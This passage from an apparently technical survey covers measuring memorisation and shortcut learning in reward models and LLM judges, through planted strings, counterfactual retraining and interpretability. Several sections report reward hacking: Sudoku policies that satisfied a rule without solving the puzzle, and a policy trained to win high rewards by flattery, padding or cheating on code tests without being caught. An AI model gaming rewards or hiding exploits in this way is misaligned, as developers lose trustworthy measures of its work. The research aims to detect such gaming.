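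A test of a judge is easier to interpret when the tester damages the output being rated rather than the evidence given to the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that heavily corrupted evidence reduced a Llama model's accuracy on English claims from 80% to 16.84%, while a DeepSeek judge's rating of the model's reasoning fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The judge may have missed bad reasoning, or the model may have reasoned well from false evidence and reached a wrong conclusion.

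### Disliking the unfamiliar

A reward model may take the shortcut of giving low scores to any text unlike its training data. Held-out families of degenerate outputs are a poor test for this shortcut because they are usually unlike the training data too. A low score could mean that the model has learned to penalise the fault or that it is using the shortcut.

An early method for detecting unfamiliar text ran the two together. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in the prompts and summaries that a scalar reward model compared. To detect the altered text, they borrowed a measure called the energy score from image and text classification. For a prompt with two responses that score r₀ and r₁, it is

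$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big)$$

A high S is supposed to mean that the text is unfamiliar. S detected heavy damage more easily than light damage, and changes to the responses more easily than changes to the prompts. But S is computed from the rewards. If the two responses score 2 and 1, S is about −2.3, and if they score −2 and −3, it is about 1.7. Two fluent but unhelpful summaries could also score −2 and −3, and S would mark them as just as unfamiliar as any other pair with those scores. Adding a constant to both scores also changes S, even though the difference between the scores stays the same.

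The damaged summaries were both unfamiliar and bad, so the experiment could not separate the two explanations. A tester can separate them by varying familiarity and quality independently. All four responses below answer a Welsh-speaking user who asks for the capital of Australia and will accept a reply in Welsh or English.

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help. |
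| Unfamiliar | Canberra yw prifddinas Awstralia. | lantern seventeen of prising Tuesday the the |

A reward model that penalises only unfamiliar text would accept both responses in the top row and reject both in the bottom row. The informative cases are therefore the stock reply, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use in one of their tests, and the Welsh answer. Before using the Welsh answer, the tester should check that the underlying language model can read Welsh, because otherwise a failure may only reflect poor Welsh.

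Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain all of Master-RM's result. Its added bad examples were fluent sentences, and it learned to reject phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." that are common in ordinary solutions. Reward models also don't always penalise unfamiliar text before hardening. Pang and colleagues' classifier accepted most of the invalid grids with unfamiliar endings, and in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, optimised gibberish scored far above the reference answers. Hardening on random tokens could still teach a model to penalise anything unusual.

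Loops are a useful check for this because language models assign them high probability. He and colleagues measured the perplexity of Wikipedia text under the language model GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens the model treats as equally likely, and it fell from 21.8 to 8.1 after they appended 30 copies of the text's last four tokens. A reward model that rejected only improbable text would therefore accept long loops.

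### When a crude shortcut is good enough

A developer who only wants to prevent a collapse in one training run may not need a reward model that has learned the fault itself. If every prompt asks for a worked solution, no good answer has fewer than ten words, so a rule that rejects outputs shorter than that rejects no good answers. Even if 3% of good answers were that short, the rule would lower the true positive rate by at most 3 percentage points, and the policy would probably learn to write slightly longer correct answers. That loss is small compared with the harm from a judge that accepts 90% of empty answers.

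A policy can satisfy the rule without doing the task. A length rule rewards padding, and a policy can get around a rule against exact repetition by changing a word each time. In two of the Sudoku experiments, the policies satisfied the rule without solving the puzzle, one by ending its grids in 7 and the other by avoiding repeats in the last nine cells. A shortcut is therefore good enough only if it also works on the outputs the policy produces next, and the developer has to train a policy to find out whether it does.

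A drop in accuracy on altered inputs doesn't show whether a reward model has learned the fault or a shortcut either. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports a correlation of only −0.26 between such drops and later policy performance (p = 0.47). These figures imply a sample of about ten, which is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The paper also reports that a measure based on changes in the reward model's whole confidence distribution predicted policy performance much better.

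If a crude rule is enough, it is usually better to write it as code, as Yu and colleagues did for loops and excessive length. The developer then knows the cut-off and can turn the rule off for prompts that call for a short or repetitive answer. A shortcut inside the reward model has no visible cut-off, and it remains when someone uses the model for another project. A rule against short answers that did no harm on worked solutions would reject correct one-word answers to trivia questions, so the paired controls need repeating whenever the prompts change.

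## Measuring memorisation directly

A developer can measure memorisation directly by training the reward model with and without a string and comparing the scores the string receives. With the tests described so far, a developer can only infer memorisation from failures.

### The counterfactual definition

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined this comparison for classifiers. Let S be the training set, and let example i have the input x_i and the label y_i. The memorisation of example i is

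$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr\big[h_{S}(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr\big[h_{S \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

where h_S is a model trained on the whole set, h_{S∖i} is one trained without example i, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training. For example, if 95% of judges hardened on "Solution" reject it, and 90% of judges hardened without it also do, the value is 0.05. Feldman treats a label as memorised if the value exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

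Feldman argues that memorisation is often useful. When data contains many rare kinds of example, a model may see only one of a given kind, and it can get that kind right only by storing the label. A single copied prompt among thousands of opening phrases would be such a case. Even if that prompt had a high memorisation value, the model might still have learned something about other copied prompts, because storing one example can also change how the model scores similar ones.

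Training a separate pair of models for every string would take too much compute, and random differences between the two runs would hide the effect of one string. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems by reusing the same models for every example. They trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they took the average accuracy of the models trained on it and subtracted that of the others. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-option report written from a template scored 0.04. The ranking of documents became fairly stable with about 100 models.

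The template report scored low because the training data contained many others like it. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies had lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39). If the hardening data contain both "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Let's solve the problem step by step.", leaving out either one changes little, so neither appears memorised even if the model has stored the phrase. The tester therefore needs to remove near-duplicates first, or hold out each group of them together.

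### Planted strings

A less demanding method is to plant artificial strings in the training data and compare them with similar strings that were left out. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a language model on it. Of all the numbers they could have planted, the model gave this one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the next most likely number.

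The comparison only works between strings made in the same way. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a decent English model assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", whichever of the two it was trained on. Similarly, a reward model might already score a colon below "Solution" before hardening, so the same ordering afterwards would not show that the model had memorised the colon.

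Memorisation can also start before a model overfits. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of training text, and stopped training when the loss on held-out data was lowest. Given the first few digits, the model completed the number. A hardened reward model may therefore have memorised some of its training data even if training was stopped early.

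Scalar reward models may be especially prone to memorisation. The technical report *Command A* (2025) says that Cohere's reward models tended to memorise heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data.

### Applying the test to a hardened reward model

The same method works for degenerate outputs:

1. Generate several hundred strings by one process, such as asking one language model for opening sentences, and remove near-duplicates.
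2. Put a random half of the strings in the hardening data and keep the rest (the unseen siblings) out.
3. Score all the strings before and after hardening, each relative to ordinary answers to the same prompt, because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary.

Let B be the average relative score before hardening, S the average for the seen strings afterwards, and U the average for their unseen siblings. The drop in the seen strings' score then splits into two parts:

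$$\underbrace{B - S}_{\text{total drop}} = \underbrace{(B - U)}_{\text{generalised}} + \underbrace{(U - S)}_{\text{memorised}}$$

Because the split is random, the unseen siblings' scores are roughly what the seen strings would have scored if the developer had left them out of training. Feldman's definition supports this shortcut because average memorisation over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones.

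The numbers below are invented for two hardened scalar reward models.

| | Before hardening | Seen strings | Unseen siblings | Total drop | Generalised | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1.0 | −6.0 | −4.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 (21%) |
| Model B | +1.0 | −6.0 | +0.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 (93%) |

Testing only on the training strings would show no difference between the two models. But model B still scores the unseen sibling strings half a point above ordinary answers, so a policy trained on its scores would get a higher reward for writing them.

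For a developer, the score of the unseen siblings matters more than the memorised share. Suppose a third model gives the seen strings −9.0 and the unseen siblings −4.5. Memorisation accounts for 4.5 points of its 10-point drop, or 45%, but the model protects against new strings from this process as well as model A does.

The measured amount of memorisation also depends on whether we use scores or probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a string that scores 4.5 points below an ordinary answer loses the comparison with a probability of 98.9%, and one that scores 6.0 points below loses with 99.8%. Measured in probabilities, model A's memorisation is therefore less than one percentage point, while model B's is still about 62 points. Probabilities are closer to what decides a comparison, but they change little near 0% and 100%, so memorisation in those ranges is easier to see in scores.

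With a judge, the tester can replace the three scores with false positive rates. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the strings before hardening, then none of the seen strings and 10% of the unseen ones afterwards. Of the 80-point fall on seen strings, 70 points generalised and 10 were memorised. If both rates after hardening are zero, the tester can compare the probabilities that the judge assigns to YES and NO, which may still differ between seen and unseen strings.

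### Limits of the planted-string test

Testing on unseen siblings measures generalisation only within one family, and a reward model that had learned a shortcut such as "short means bad" would also pass. The tester therefore still needs leave-one-family-out testing and paired controls.

One training run isn't enough either. With 200 strings in each half and a standard deviation of 3 across strings' scores, the margin of error on model A's 1.5 points is about 0.6. That margin accounts only for variation from the choice of strings. Another run with a different random seed might memorise more or less, and adding strings to the first run would not show how much runs differ.

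A reasonable design uses three random splits and trains two models on each split, with the halves swapped. Each string is then seen in three runs and unseen in three, so differences in how bad the strings are cancel out. Li and colleagues' judge took 33 GPU-hours per run, and at that rate six runs would take about 200 GPU-hours. Six runs may be enough to estimate the average over hundreds of strings, but they are far too few to rank individual strings by memorisation.

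### Measurements in reward models

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) report the closest published measurement. They trained scalar reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on two public sets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each set, they trained 25 models, leaving each comparison out of the training data for five of them. They measured memorisation of a comparison as the average probability of preferring the right answer among models trained on it, minus the average among models not trained on it.

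Most comparisons showed little memorisation. In PRISM, the heavily memorised comparisons tended to have a short preferred answer, sometimes a single word. Verhoeven and colleagues explain that the models had learned to favour longer answers and had to memorise the exceptions.

If hardening works similarly, a low memorisation score could be misleading. Preferring a full solution to an opening phrase fits the rule that longer is better, so the model could reject unseen phrases by that rule alone. The memorisation would then appear in how it scores short correct answers. A tester could check this by planting such answers too, with half of them in the training data labelled as good. If the reward model scored the seen answers well and the unseen ones badly, it would have memorised exceptions to a length rule.

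Another of their findings suggests that hardening could cause heavy memorisation. One of the strongest predictors of memorisation was how much the person had preferred the winning answer. When the preference was larger, the models did better on comparisons they had trained on, but hardly better on held-out ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that training can safely lower the loss by widening the score gap on easy comparisons. A good answer paired with gibberish is about the easiest comparison possible. In PRISM, however, the training objective used the size of the preference, which may explain part of the result.

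The amounts of memorisation would probably differ in ordinary training. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out data was best after one. They also updated only a small set of added parameters, which usually reduces memorisation. They held each comparison out of only five models, so the individual estimates are noisy, but a smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results.

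Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested whether a policy reproduces the data used to train its reward model. A model fine-tuned directly on a set of code examples memorised 17.6% of them, while a policy trained with a reward model that had seen those examples memorised only 0.9%. A reward is a single number, so it passes little of the reward model's training text on to the policy. A policy's outputs are therefore poor evidence of what its reward model has memorised.

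Part of this experiment resembles a planted-string test. Pappu and colleagues put 100 invented file paths containing personal details into about 1,500 code examples labelled as good. Reward models trained on this data clearly separated the good examples from the bad ones, while a reward model that had not seen the data barely did. But they did not score any unseen paths of the same kind, so the models may have either stored the 100 paths or learned a rule about personal details in paths.

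One of their policies, trained with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, collapsed into answering every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to favour comments, which made up 40% to 50% of the lines in one part of the data where every example was labelled as good. The reward model could have learned this without memorising any particular comment.

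To save compute, Pappu and colleagues compared each model with one fixed control that had seen none of the test data. That works for long passages of code, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. For a hardened reward model, the equivalent control is the model before hardening. If we compared only with that control, we would attribute the whole 7.0-point drop to memorisation in both model A and model B, so we need the unseen siblings to tell the two models apart.

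No published study appears to have measured counterfactual memorisation of degenerate outputs in either scalar reward models or judges. It is therefore unknown how much of Master-RM's low error rate on its own training sentences comes from memorisation.

### Influence estimates

Comparing the same retrained models can also measure how training on one string changes the score of another. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual influence, and memorisation is a string's influence on itself. In one of their examples, a news report had an influence of 0.17 on itself and 0.12 on a nearly identical report outside the training data. Another report had an influence of 0.14 on itself and 0.07 on a looser rewording. In a reward model, the same calculation could measure how much training on "Solution" lowers the score of "Answer:" or of an empty string.

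Influence functions are a way to estimate this without retraining. They use the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss on an example. If the developer removed example z from n training examples, the loss on another example z′ would rise by roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The estimate is large when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also helps with z′. Setting z′ = z gives an estimate of memorisation, and Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, used influence functions for this purpose.

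Influence functions treat the removal of an example as a small change to a fully trained model. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found such estimates fragile in deep networks and computationally demanding. In hardening data, removing one of 200 similar strings changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the other 199. Adding up the 200 estimates can therefore greatly understate the effect of removing the whole group. Influence functions may still help a developer choose which strings to test, but retraining on a few splits is the only reliable check on them.

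### Evidence from internal features

Another approach is to look for the internal features that lower a degenerate output's score. In the forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs describes using sparse autoencoders to study a 7-billion-parameter scalar reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a small number of active features, chosen here from about 32,000 per layer. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. Riggs then ablated (removed) individual features and recalculated the reward.

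One feature responded to repeated text and lowered the reward. Removing it closed most of the reward gap between repeated answers and comparable answers without repetition. A second feature responded to punctuation after repeated text, and removing both made three of four test answers score about equally. Averaged over five questions, the removal had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated answers. Some of the gap remained even after Riggs removed the next few most relevant features.

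A feature that responds to repeats across several questions is evidence against the idea that the model only stored particular strings. But the feature could still implement the shortcut "repetition means bad". Also, nobody had hardened this model on loops, and the test prompts were under 100 tokens, so the result may not hold for long loops.

Features can expose shortcuts that a planted-string test would miss. Riggs found several features that penalised parts of web addresses, and the model scored an answer with a made-up address below an irrelevant fact about Paris. A commenter found that, in training comparisons where only one of the two answers contained "https://", it was in the rejected answer 940 times and the preferred one 199 times. The penalty also applied to addresses that were not in the data, so a planted-string test could have counted it as generalisation.

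The two methods could be combined on a hardened model. If removing a repetition feature raised the scores of seen loops and unseen siblings equally, both would depend on the same general mechanism. If it raised only the siblings' scores, something else, possibly memorisation, would be keeping the seen loops' scores low. If it changed neither, the result would be hard to interpret, because the autoencoder may have missed the relevant feature or split it into several, as the remaining gap in Riggs's experiment suggests.

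In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier, the auditor, to detect undeserved high scores from a scalar reward model's activations. Its bad examples came from a policy trained to get high rewards without being caught. On 500 good and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high rewards, the auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the good ones and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. The activations therefore contained information that the reward model's score did not reflect.

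Beigi and colleagues also tested the auditor on kinds of exploit it had not been trained on. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good response above a random exploitative one, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Training and test exploits | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same kind | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Flattering agreement and excessive length, in either direction | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Cheating on code tests and either of the others | 0.55 to 0.62 |

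Detection transferred well between flattery and length, but was only slightly better than chance when one of the two was cheating on code. None of the tests used degenerate outputs, and a penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged the attacking policy from writing them.

An auditor of this kind could flag degenerate outputs that a reward model overrates, but it would not measure what the reward model had memorised. The auditor is also trained on examples and could memorise them. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the reward model's activations distinguish good responses from bad ones, and the reward model may not use that information to compute its score.
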